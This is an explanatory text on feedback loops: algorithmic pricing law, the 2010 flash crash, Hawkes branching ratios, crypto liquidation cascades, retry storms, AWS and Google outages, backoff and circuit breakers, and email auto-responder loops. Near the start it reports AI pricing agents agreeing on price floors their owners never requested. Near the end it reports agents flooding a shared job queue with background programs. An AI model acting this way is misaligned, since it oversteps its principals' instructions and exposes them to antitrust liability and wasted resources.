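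Human sellers who agreed on price floors, as Anthropic's agents did, would break this rule. Matching prices on a public board is closer to the parallel conduct that the law tolerates. Calvano and colleagues note that their Q-learners never communicated and so fall outside a policy aimed at explicit agreements. The advertisers' truce at $2.01 and $2.02 would be a form of bid rigging, which Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* lists among the agreements that both the Sherman Act and California's Cartwright Act prohibit.

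Recent court cases have dealt mainly with pricing software that competitors share. In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, hotel guests allege that casino-hotels in Atlantic City sent private data on prices and occupancy to a program called Rainmaker. The program allegedly combined the data with competitors' figures and recommended room rates, which the hotels charged 90 percent of the time. A lower court dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the hotels themselves. On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit reversed and held that the alleged facts, which the guests still have to prove, could support a finding of conspiracy.

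The Third Circuit's decision to let an algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels proceed was the first time a federal appeals court had allowed such a claim past a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies the pooling of confidential data as an important difference between the cases.

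Since 1 January 2026, California has had its own rules for "common" pricing algorithms, which Cleary Gottlieb defines as algorithms that have at least two users and draw on competitors' data. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, explain that the law prohibits the same conduct as before but makes it easier to bring a case. At the federal level, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies last issued such guidelines in 2000.

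Neither appeals case involved agents that each worked for a different seller and reached an understanding their owners had not requested. Owners of such agents would still face legal risk, because courts accept circumstantial evidence of an agreement, and a saved message proposing a price floor is more direct evidence than plaintiffs usually have.

A pricing agent can still act alone, for example by setting a price floor based on its own costs. Even a perturbation test needs care, because raising a price to see whether a rival follows resembles what the Federal Trade Commission alleges Amazon did with Project Nessie. Proposing that both sides stop cutting prices is even riskier, so a general instruction to seek a truce with the other agent would be unsafe for a pricing agent.

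## The 2010 flash crash and other trading cascades

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. A few shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The programs trading in this *flash crash* could see prices and quantities but not who was trading, whereas the booksellers' and advertisers' programs could watch a particular rival.

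The crash began with the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract that tracks an index of large US companies and was then worth about $50,000. The US securities and futures regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report that autumn, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted its summary.

### Nineteen minutes on 6 May

News about the European debt crisis had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5 percent. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

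At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, the same company had used both manual trading and programs that took account of price, time and volume, and had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts.

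| Time (p.m.) | Events in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts. Fast traders are among the first buyers and build up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 of these contracts. The price falls by about 3 percent. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their net holding. The price falls by another 1.7 percent. |
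| 2:45:28 | The exchange stops trading for five seconds. Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then begins to rise. |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes. |

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records that identify the account behind every trade. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, which buy and sell constantly but hold very little. Over the four days they studied, these 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and a slower group of market makers never held more than 1,500. The two groups together could absorb only a small part of a 75,000-contract sale.

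The researchers also compared the fast traders' behavior during the crash with their behavior on the three previous days. The relationship between the traders' purchases and price changes stayed the same. The traders were following their usual rules in a market with far fewer buyers.

### Volume without buyers

High volume often means that many people are willing to trade, so a seller who keeps to a fixed share of the volume normally avoids flooding the market. On 6 May, much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth. The selling program had sold some of those contracts itself, and each resale allowed it to sell more. In *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, the economist Marron (2010) described this as the positive feedback behind the crash.

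The two-number model gives a rough estimate of this loop's strength. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands m times within a minute, counting the first sale. Each one then adds m contracts to the volume, so the program sells another 0.09 × m contracts in the next minute. If m is 6, the loop gain is 0.54, and a burst of selling grows to about 2.2 times its original size before it dies out. Selling would run away only if each contract changed hands at least 12 times a minute.

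Even if trading was that fast in the last seconds before the halt, the program measured volume over a whole minute, so it could hardly have responded to a 14-second burst before trading stopped. A second, faster loop probably contributed more to the price drop at that point. Fast traders sold to reduce their holdings, which lowered the price. Buyers held back because prices were moving so quickly, so the next sale lowered the price further.

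A participant could have seen part of this, because the exchange published every trade and the orders waiting at the ten nearest price levels on each side. The falling price and the collapse in buy orders were both visible, but the selling program ignored them. The published data did not identify traders, so no participant could see that the same 16 accounts were doing so much of the buying and selling. Investigators with account records could see that these accounts had traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

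### The dispute over the trigger

The regulators' summary emphasizes the large sell order. But during the 13 minutes before the halt, the program executing it sold only about 35,000 contracts, while all the traders reducing their positions that day sold more than 80,000 net. Kirilenko and colleagues also report that the data company Nanex argued the program never submitted orders for immediate sale, whereas a study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half its orders were for immediate sale.

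US authorities later accused Navinder Sarao, a British trader, of *spoofing*, which means placing orders without intending to fill them, to mislead other traders. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, the CFTC alleged that Sarao's large sell orders had "directly contributed" to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) disagreed in *The Flash Crash*. *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* quotes their conclusion that it was "highly unlikely" that the spoofing could have caused the crash. They attributed the crash to market conditions combined with a large sell order carried out disruptively.

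In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) thought there was "no one culprit". Sellers were already struggling to find buyers before the 75,000-contract program began.

These accounts disagree about what triggered the crash, but identifying the trigger would not explain the reaction that kept prices falling. The selling program continued to sell during the recovery. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute. If it completed the order by 2:51, it sold the other 40,000 at about 7,000 a minute, probably because the crash had produced so much volume. Prices rose even though the program was selling more than twice as fast as before, so its selling alone cannot explain the fall. The missing buyers must have mattered at least as much.

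### Counting events that cause other events

Trades and price changes come in bursts, and a burst can have two different causes. News may prompt many traders to act at once, or one trade may set off others. The *Hawkes model* separates the two. It assumes that the expected rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ nβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the base rate of events that come from outside, such as reactions to news. The sum adds a contribution from each earlier event, which occurred at time tᵢ. Each contribution is largest immediately after the event and then fades at a speed set by β. With n = 0.5 and β = 1 per second, an event initially raises the rate by 0.5 per second. The increase falls to 0.18 per second after one second and about 0.02 per second after three.

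The number n is the *branching ratio*, the average number of further events that one event directly sets off. Those events set off others, so one outside event produces, on average,

1 + n + n² + n³ + ... = 1 / (1 − n)

events, including itself, as long as n is below 1. If n is 0.5, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., or 2. If n is 0.9, it is 10. In the first case, one of the two events had an earlier event as its cause, and in the second case nine of the ten did. In a steady market, n is therefore also the share of events that earlier events caused.

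The branching ratio plays the same role as the loop gain. Each burst dies out if the ratio is below 1, and activity grows exponentially for as long as the ratio stays above 1. Small changes also matter more near 1. An increase from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the average burst from 2 events to about 2.2, while an increase from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it from 10 to 20.

### A proposed warning sign

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, suggested using n to warn of flash crashes. They fitted the model to changes in the E-mini's price from 1998 to 2010, in windows of 10 to 30 minutes. Their estimate of n rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, and they linked the increase to automated trading.

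The paper then compares 6 May with 27 April 2010, when a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt and the market had a similar price drop and trading volume. On 27 April, the estimate of n stayed within its usual range, as expected if traders were reacting to news. On 6 May, it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at the peak of the crash. In the model, this is an increase from about 3.6 to 20 events for every outside event.

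At 2:30, the trading rates on the two days still looked alike, but on 6 May n was already above the level it exceeds only 5 percent of the time. The big selling program started two minutes later, so if the value of n was right, the market had become unusually reactive without it.

This threshold would be hard to use as an alarm. Filimonov and Sornette took a reading every five minutes, or about 80 a day, and about four of those would cross the threshold on an average day. One crash and one comparison day are also too few to show how often a high reading comes before a crash.

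Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) raised the main objection in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*. They allowed the influence of past events to fade much more slowly and fitted the model to two months of data at a time. Their estimate of n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. They argued that 30-minute windows miss slow reactions, and that n had appeared to rise because faster trading brought more of the reactions inside the window. To test this, they simulated data with n fixed at 1 and analyzed it with the earlier method, which produced a similar false rise.

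Hardiman and colleagues reserved judgement on whether n could warn of a flash crash. If n is always near 1, a value near 1 does not indicate danger, so a warning would have to come from changes in the short-term estimate of n.

Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013). They simulated price changes that never triggered each other, so the true n was 0, and varied the number of events from day to day as in the real market. When they fitted the model to two months at a time, it estimated n at around 1 for most of 1998 to 2012, because it attributed the clusters of events on busy days to triggering. A standard check of the fit did not reveal the mistake. In another simulation, they joined two stretches of data that each had an n of 0.5 but had base rates 60 percent apart, and the model estimated n at 1.

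This reply weakens the case that the market is always close to runaway, and it defends the use of short windows, in which conditions change less. It also raises doubt about the 2012 result, because activity changed enormously within minutes on 6 May, and a sudden rise in outside orders could have raised the estimate of n even in a short window.

Sornette (2026) points out in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* that researchers usually require n to stay below 1, which prevents them from finding a brief runaway. In his simulations, n was 0.65 except during one short episode at 1.35. A standard fit gave a typical estimate of 0.96, which looks like a market that is always close to a runaway. His alternative method tests whether a temporary rise in n or in the base rate better explains a burst. When the burst came only from outside, the method wrongly detected a runaway in fewer than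 1 percent of cases. If the analyst does not know how quickly reactions fade, the method can still show whether n went above 1, but not by how much. A wrong assumption about that speed can make an outside surge look like a runaway.

Other recent work gives little support for n as a general measure of stress. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) examined 2,787 electricity contracts and found a typical n of 0.952 in normal periods and 0.956 in stressed ones. The estimate was higher under stress for only slightly more than half the contracts. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026) found that a higher n with a lower base rate, or the reverse, can often fit stock price data equally well.

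### What a trading halt can do

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange caused the five-second halt on 6 May. Many traders leave *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The exchange halts trading when a chain of these orders would move the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points, or about 0.6 percent at the time. During the halt, traders can add, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

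The regulators found that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the five-second halt, which was a long time for programs that react in milliseconds. They concluded that a pause can give traders time to reassess and programs time to reset. The timing supports this conclusion, since the price had been falling until the halt and steadied right after it. But lower prices might have attracted buyers anyway, and with only one halt there is nothing to compare it with.

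In the stock market at about the same time, pauses did harm. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for faulty data and excessive risk. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but many happened together, and a significant number of firms then left the market. Their customers' sell orders kept arriving. With no real buyers left in some shares, sales went through at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that market makers post far from the current price to meet a formal duty to quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled them.

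The exchange's halt stopped buyers and sellers at the same time and collected new orders from both, while the firms' own pauses removed mostly buyers. An agent that leaves a loop can therefore make matters worse if its activity was also helping to stabilize the other participants.

The prospect of a halt may also make traders rush to sell before it starts, which is known as the magnet effect. Suppose an exchange stops trading in a share for five minutes after a 10 percent fall, and the share has already fallen by 8 percent. An owner who needs to sell today may do so at once to avoid being locked in. If many owners do this, they push the price down to the threshold, and the halt rule strengthens the feedback loop it was meant to break. The incentive to sell early should be weaker when the halt is short or hard to predict. The E-mini halt lasted only five seconds, so its success is weak evidence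 about longer halts.

The flash crash showed that expectations about a safety rule can affect trading. Firms told regulators that they did not know which trades the exchanges would cancel. If a firm bought shares cheaply and sold something else to balance the risk, a cancellation would undo the purchase but not the sale. This made some firms less willing to buy during the crash.

The existing market-wide halts did not take effect on 6 May because the fall did not reach their thresholds. The SEC and the exchanges soon introduced a trial rule that halted trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price changed by 10 percent within five minutes. They also considered price bands, which block trades outside a range but let trading continue inside it. A price band would have blocked the penny trades without making anyone wait, so it might create less of a rush.

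### Forced sales of cryptocurrency in October 2025

A cascade on 10 October 2025 left a more complete public record. According to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), the trigger was a surprise announcement of US tariffs on Chinese goods. Within 24 hours, exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of traders' positions.

These traders had borrowed to increase their bets. Someone who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10 percent, as *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains. The exchange's software closes the position when the deposit runs low, which is called *liquidation*, so that the exchange avoids losses of its own. The resulting sale lowers the price and can push other traders' deposits below the required minimum. Each exchange publishes its rules, so traders knew how the loop worked, but they could not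 stop it because the exchange's software made the sales.

Every forced trade on the exchange Hyperliquid is public. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) could therefore calculate a branching ratio from two measured quantities instead of fitting one to the timing of events. In the first half hour, a billion dollars of forced sales would have lowered prices by about 3.3 percent, and a fall of that size would have forced about $195 million of further sales. This gives a ratio of about 0.195, the highest of the episode. Later, each dollar of sales moved prices much more, but far fewer positions remained to liquidate, so the ratio fell to 0.14 and then 0.03.

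A feedback value of 0.195 would have enlarged the initial shock by only about a quarter, which suggests that Hyperliquid suffered mainly from one very large shock that hit many leveraged positions at once. Almost 88 percent of the forced selling took place within 30 minutes.

Garcia Seuma made a second estimate of 0.12 by comparing $644 million of forced sales in the first half hour with a total of $733 million by the end. This estimate is likely to be too low because it treats all sales in the first half hour as the original shock, although some were probably reactions to other sales. A third estimate, based on the timing of sales as in the Hawkes model, was about 0.56 in the calm market beforehand, when the direct measurement was only 0.03. Garcia Seuma attributes the higher figure to clustering unrelated to a cascade. Filimonov and Sornette produced the same kind of false reading in their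 simulations.

Hyperliquid also had a way to weaken the loop without stopping trading. Its backstop, a fund that takes over failing positions, absorbed 63 percent of the forced selling without sending it to the market. In the worst minute, the exchange liquidated $641 million, and the backstop took $576 million of it, leaving about $64 million that could push down the market price directly.

The backstop did not remove the losses, and Hyperliquid also resorted to auto-deleveraging, in which an exchange cuts or closes other traders' positions to cover losses it cannot pass on in the market. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts that day's total at about $2.05 billion, in an episode concentrated within five minutes.

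Garcia Seuma also looked for warning signs in seven crypto cascades from 2022 to 2025. The effect of each sale on prices rose sharply during all seven, but only modestly beforehand. Neither the amount of borrowing, nor the fragility of the market, nor their product predicted how severe a cascade would be. Seven events are a small sample, and Garcia Seuma could not test a detailed map of the prices at which positions would be liquidated.

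The low branching ratio applies only to Hyperliquid. The same currencies trade on many exchanges, so a forced sale on one can lower prices on the others and set off liquidations there, which can then affect the first exchange again. Suppose two exchanges each have an internal ratio of 0.2, and every dollar of forced sales on either one also causes 85 cents of forced sales on the other. The combined ratio is 1.05, which is enough for a runaway, but an engineer who checked only one exchange would find it far from danger. Garcia Seuma did not measure this wider loop but predicts that exchanges without a similar backstop will have higher ratios.

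## Retry storms in computer services

When a program sends a request to an online service and gets no answer in time, it usually sends the request again. This helps if a network fault lost the first request, but if the service was slow because it was overloaded, the repeat adds to the load. When many clients (the programs that send requests) do this at once, they can create a *retry storm*, in which repeated requests keep a service overloaded after the original problem has gone. The forced sales of cryptocurrency slowed as exchanges ran out of positions to liquidate, but a retry storm has no such natural end because clients keep sending new requests.

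### How ten seconds of trouble becomes a lasting failure

Huang and colleagues give the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Background work briefly cuts its capacity to 600. Clients start to retry their requests, which raises the load to 1,400. The capacity then returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400, so the service remains overloaded.

To see why the service does not recover, suppose each client waits one second for an answer and then sends one more copy of its request. While capacity is down, 100 more requests arrive each second than the service can handle. After six seconds, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take one second to reach the front. Clients then begin to time out and send copies, and the queue soon grows by 800 requests a second. If the interference lasts ten seconds, about 3,000 requests are left in the queue.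 Even at full speed, the service now needs three seconds to reach a new request, and by then the client has stopped waiting.

The service still does the work because it does not detect that the clients have stopped waiting for the answer. Engineers call the total completed work *throughput* and the useful part *goodput*. In this state, throughput is at its maximum and goodput is close to zero. If the interference had ended within six seconds, no request would have timed out and the queue would have emptied by itself.

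Operators can end the failure by turning some requests away, which engineers call *load shedding*. Every request arrives twice, so the total load falls below 1,000 only when new requests fall below 500.

| Stage | Capacity | New requests | Repeats | Total load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Interference, once retries start | 600 | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Interference over | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |
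| Operators admit 600 | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Operators admit 450 | 1,000 | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Queue cleared | 1,000 | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Operators admit everyone | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 700 |

The service fails at 600 new requests a second with a full queue and copes with 700 once the queue is empty. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this threshold:

safe load = normal capacity / maximum amplification

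Here the safe level is 1,000 / 2, or 500. Allowing clients two retries can triple the load, which lowers the safe level to 333, and with unlimited retries no load is safe.

Load shedding can be slow. After ten minutes of failure, about 240,000 requests would be waiting. If 450 new requests arrived each second, the queue would shrink by only 100 a second and take 40 minutes to clear. Restarting the servers discards the queue at once, which helps explain why operators often resort to it.

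### The sustaining effect as the root cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the framework that Huang and colleagues later extended. The 2021 paper treats the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause of a metastable failure, because many different triggers can start the same loop. In the example, a surge of users or a faulty update could have had the same effect as the background work, so preventing only the background work would leave the service open to the other two.

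Bronson and colleagues also observe that the root cause is often a feature that makes the system more efficient or reliable. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives retries as a good example. Adding retries lowers the daily error rate, so a team that watches only this number will think the service has improved, but the same change can turn a small outage into a retry storm.

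Caches, which store copies of frequent answers, create a similar risk. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90 percent of requests, the service can handle 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. Operators accept this risk because enough spare capacity to survive a cache failure would be much more expensive.

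Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports to find out how common these failures are. They found 21 metastable failures and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organizations. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures. Engineers' errors triggered about 45 percent and load spikes about 35 percent, and many incidents had several triggers. The outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, and one lasted more than three days.

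Companies mostly publish reports about serious outages, so the survey cannot show how often small retry storms occur. Many reports also lacked detail, so the researchers had to judge whether a loop was present. However, one case supports the idea of a safe load: a database cluster running at 10 to 30 percent of capacity suffered a large trigger and many retries, and recovered without help once the trigger was gone.

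### The AWS outage of October 2025

Retries within Amazon's own systems prolonged an outage on 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the trigger to two copies of a program that updates internet addresses. One copy was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one, which the other copy then deleted as out of date. This left DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services depend on, without an address in the Northern Virginia region.

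The database became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, and engineers had restored its addresses by 2:25 a.m. AWS rents out virtual computers that run on its physical servers. A management program checks each physical server every few minutes to renew a *lease*, and a server without a valid lease cannot accept new virtual computers. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two hours by the time engineers restored the addresses.

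When the database came back, the management program tried to renew leases on a very large number of servers. The attempts took so long that they timed out before finishing, and the program then queued more. AWS describes this state as "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines running the management program, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., about three hours after the database recovered. Virtual computers already running kept working, but starting new ones did not fully return to normal until 1:50 p.m.

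The backlog also led to a feedback loop in the automatic health checks. Some new virtual computers entered service before their network settings had arrived, so the checks alternated between failure and success. Each failure removed equipment from service, and the next success brought it back. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays caused more equipment to be removed. Engineers stopped the loop by disabling automatic removal.

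AWS planned to test lease recovery regularly and to limit incoming work in related systems according to queue length. Such a limit does not require anyone to identify the trigger.

### Predicting a storm

Testing a live service for every possible failure is too slow and expensive. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) starts with a mathematical model that tracks only how many requests are queued and how many are waiting for a retry. Within seconds, the model shows which settings look dangerous. Engineers then check those settings in a simulation, on a dummy service running on real equipment, and finally on the service itself.

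In one simulation, a server could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Clients waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to 5. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but when the queue had room for 150, the server was still stuck half an hour later.

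The timeout explains the difference. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so every answer comes too late. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so the server can answer each request it accepts before the client gives up. The shorter queue turns away more requests during the surge, but the server doesn't waste time on requests that clients have abandoned.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) predicts how long recovery will take. Its main example is a simulated server with a capacity of 10 requests a second, a normal load of 9.5, a nine-second timeout and three retries. After a surge lasting 200 seconds, the server was still stuck 600 seconds later. Lowering the load to 8 brought a quick recovery.

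The formula from Huang and colleagues guarantees safety here only below 2.5 requests a second, because the service can handle about ten requests a second and three retries can quadruple the load. This limit is cautious, and a smaller cut in requests may be enough. The queue held about 100 requests, or ten seconds of work, so the answers were only slightly too late.

Researchers can also look for a state from which a system never recovers. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model in which a server handles three requests a round. When more than four requests are waiting, clients send up to three repeats a round. The table shows how many requests are waiting after a single surge, with no new requests afterwards.

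| Rounds after the surge | Surge of 8 | Surge of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 |

After the larger surge, the server handles three requests a round and receives three repeats, so seven are always waiting. The researchers prove that a system in their model can get stuck like this only if it contains a feedback loop. An ordinary queue without retries also contains a loop but always recovers, so a loop alone is not enough. To find dangerous states, they propose running two copies of the model on the same inputs, one from its normal state and one from a suspect state, and checking whether their outputs can keep differing forever.

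Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2026) argue that the order in which a server does its work matters as much as the amount. They simulated a server with a capacity of 35 requests per step and a load of 30. Clients repeated unanswered requests every four steps. After a long enough surge, the server spent more and more of its time on repeats of requests it had already answered, while new requests waited behind them and timed out.

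Longer waits between retries prevented the failure but delayed some answers. Handling first attempts before retries also prevented it, without that delay, but this works only if the server can distinguish them, for example because clients label their retries. Brooker is more skeptical about prioritizing requests in general, because in many services no clear order of priority exists or the business will not accept one.

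### What a single client can measure

A client can record how many of its requests time out, how long successful answers take, and its ratio of retries to first attempts. In the example from Huang and colleagues, that ratio rises from 0 to 1. A crashed server, a broken network connection or an overloaded server can each cause such a rise. More retries do little harm if the server has crashed or the connection is broken, but they prolong the failure if the server is overloaded.

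A client that keeps listening after a timeout may receive an answer three seconds late, which shows that the server is running but has a long queue. Some servers also send an explicit "overloaded" reply, which is better evidence than silence.

The client cannot see how many others are retrying, and it cannot find out with a perturbation test. Suppose the 700 requests a second come from 700 clients. If one client stops sending requests, the load falls from 1,400 to 1,398 a second, and the client will notice no change in its timeouts. It might conclude that its behavior makes no difference, even though the storm is made up entirely of requests from clients like it.

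A client can fill this gap if it knows what software the other clients run. If all 700 run the same program, a client whose retry ratio has reached 1 can infer that the total load has probably doubled. The server can detect the overload more easily because it can measure its queue and total load directly. For this reason, engineers usually give clients fixed rules that limit the damage even if no client can recognize the storm.

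### Backoff and jitter

With *exponential backoff*, a client doubles its waiting time after each failure. It might wait 1 second before the first retry, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. If each attempt fails immediately, the client sends five retries in the first minute, while a client that retried every second would send 60. Most programs also set a maximum wait, such as 60 seconds, so that a client does not keep waiting for hours after the service recovers.

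Backoff works best when a client finishes one request before starting the next, because a longer wait then delays all its later requests. If new requests keep arriving from users, backoff may only postpone the extra load. With 700 new requests a second and two retries for each, a lasting failure eventually produces 2,100 requests a second, whether the retries wait one second or twenty. The delay still gives the server a chance to clear a short backlog before the retries arrive.

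Clients that fail at the same time will also retry at the same time if they all use the same waiting times. If 1,000 clients lose their connections at once and each waits 1 second, then 2, then 4, all of them will retry together after each wait. *Jitter* spreads out the retries by adding random variation to the waiting times. If each client instead picks a random wait between 0 and 8 seconds, about 125 retries arrive each second.

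This protection was missing in Google Cloud's June 2025 outage. As a program called Service Control restarted, its many tasks all accessed the same database table and overloaded it. Google's incident report, which Ventrata reposted on its status page, attributes this "herd effect" to the lack of randomized exponential backoff. In one large region, engineers took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to resolve the overload by slowing the restarts and sending traffic to other databases. The incident's effects lasted more than seven hours, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

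Jitter spreads requests out over time without reducing their number. It can flatten a wave that briefly exceeds capacity, but a steady load of 1,400 requests will still overload a server that can handle 1,000.

### Retry budgets and circuit breakers

A *retry budget* limits retries to a fraction of first attempts. A client can enforce it with credits. Each new request adds a tenth of a credit, and each retry uses a whole one. A client that sends 100 new requests can therefore send at most 10 retries, and it immediately returns any further failures to the user as errors.

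In the example from Huang and colleagues, a 10 percent retry budget would limit the total load to 770 requests a second. The server could clear its queue as soon as its capacity returned to 1,000, without anyone turning requests away. The safe load would rise from 500 to about 909 requests a second (1,000 / 1.1).

The retry budget lets more errors reach users when the problem is not overload. Suppose a faulty network loses 20 percent of requests at random. If clients retried every failed request once, only 4 of 100 requests would still fail. With the budget, they can retry only 10 of the 20 failures, and 2 of those retries fail, so users see 12 errors.

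Retry budgets can also compound when one service calls another. If three services in a chain each add 10 percent, the last one can receive 1.1³, or 1.33 times, the original load. That is still far less than the 27 times the original load that two retries at each stage could produce.

A *circuit breaker* stops a client from sending requests for a while. For example, it might open when 10 of the last 20 requests have failed. For the next 30 seconds, every request fails immediately inside the client without reaching the server. The client then sends one trial request. If it succeeds, normal traffic resumes, and if it fails, the breaker stays open for another 30 seconds.

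If all 700 clients had such a breaker, the server would receive only about 23 trial requests a second while the breakers were open. It could clear the backlog of 240,000 requests in about four minutes, compared with 40 minutes when operators admitted 450 requests a second. The pause gives the system time to recover, as a trading halt does, but each client decides separately when to stop.

Choosing a breaker's threshold is difficult. If a service stores its data on ten machines and one fails, about 10 percent of requests will fail. A breaker that opens at a 5 percent failure rate would also block the 90 percent of requests that still work, while one that opens at 50 percent would not protect the failed machine from retries. Breakers can also close at nearly the same time, and the delayed work they release may overload the server again. Randomly varying the pause reduces this risk.

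All four methods rely on clients following the rules. A client that ignores them gets more chances to be served than one that waits, so a server needs its own limits if its clients may not comply.

### Language-model agents and a crowded job queue

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, language-model agents without such limits managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote background programs that submitted their jobs to the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,500 requests.

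One such program running alone would need about 22 hours to send 2.4 million requests, while ten would need a little over two hours. An agent could count its own requests and rejections, and almost constant rejection was a strong sign of a crowded queue. Waiting longer would have made sense for the group, but an agent that did so alone would probably have lost places to agents that kept asking.

This resembles the advertisers' race to build faster bidding robots more than the failure in Huang and colleagues' example, because the agents had a reason to ask often even if every reply arrived on time. The figures do not show whether the flood of requests reduced the number of accepted jobs. If the system had room for only 117 jobs, the requests wasted computing without changing the total. If it spent capacity on rejecting requests, more jobs might have gone through with less polling.

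Anthropic attributes the flood to similar agents tending to make the same choice, which it also saw in its other experiments. Ordinary clients have the same problem with timing, which jitter solves, but these agents also matched each other's strategies.

Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules for using the queue. It cautions that this would depend on the agents' instructions and motivations, and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. The operator could also give each job a numbered place in the queue and notify the agent when its turn came, so that asking 30 times a second would bring no advantage.

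## Mail loops and unstable routes on the internet

Backoff and retry budgets limit the damage from a retry storm but don't identify it. The standards for email and internet routing do include rules for recognizing possible loops. The email rules take little work to apply, and one program that follows them can usually end a loop on its own. Routers that followed the routing rule treated ordinary adjustments as instability and cut off working routes, and operators eventually advised each other to turn the rule off.

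### Two vacation responders

A vacation responder answers incoming mail while its owner is away. Suppose Ann emails Ben, who is away, and then goes on holiday herself. Ben's responder answers Ann's message, Ann's responder answers that reply, and so on. Each message produces exactly one reply, so the loop gain is 1 and the traffic continues at a constant rate. If each round of two messages takes ten seconds, the programs send 17,280 messages a day.

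The standard *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (RFC 3834; Moore, 2004) describes three defenses that would stop this loop.

The first is a mark in the header, the technical information at the top of a message. An automatic reply should carry the line "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" there, and responders should not answer a message that has it. Ben's responder therefore sends one reply, and Ann's sends none.

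A responder can also leave the return address empty. Email has a return address for failure notices and automatic replies, separate from the "From" line that people see. The standard forbids responders from answering a message whose return address is empty, so the exchange again ends after Ben's first reply.

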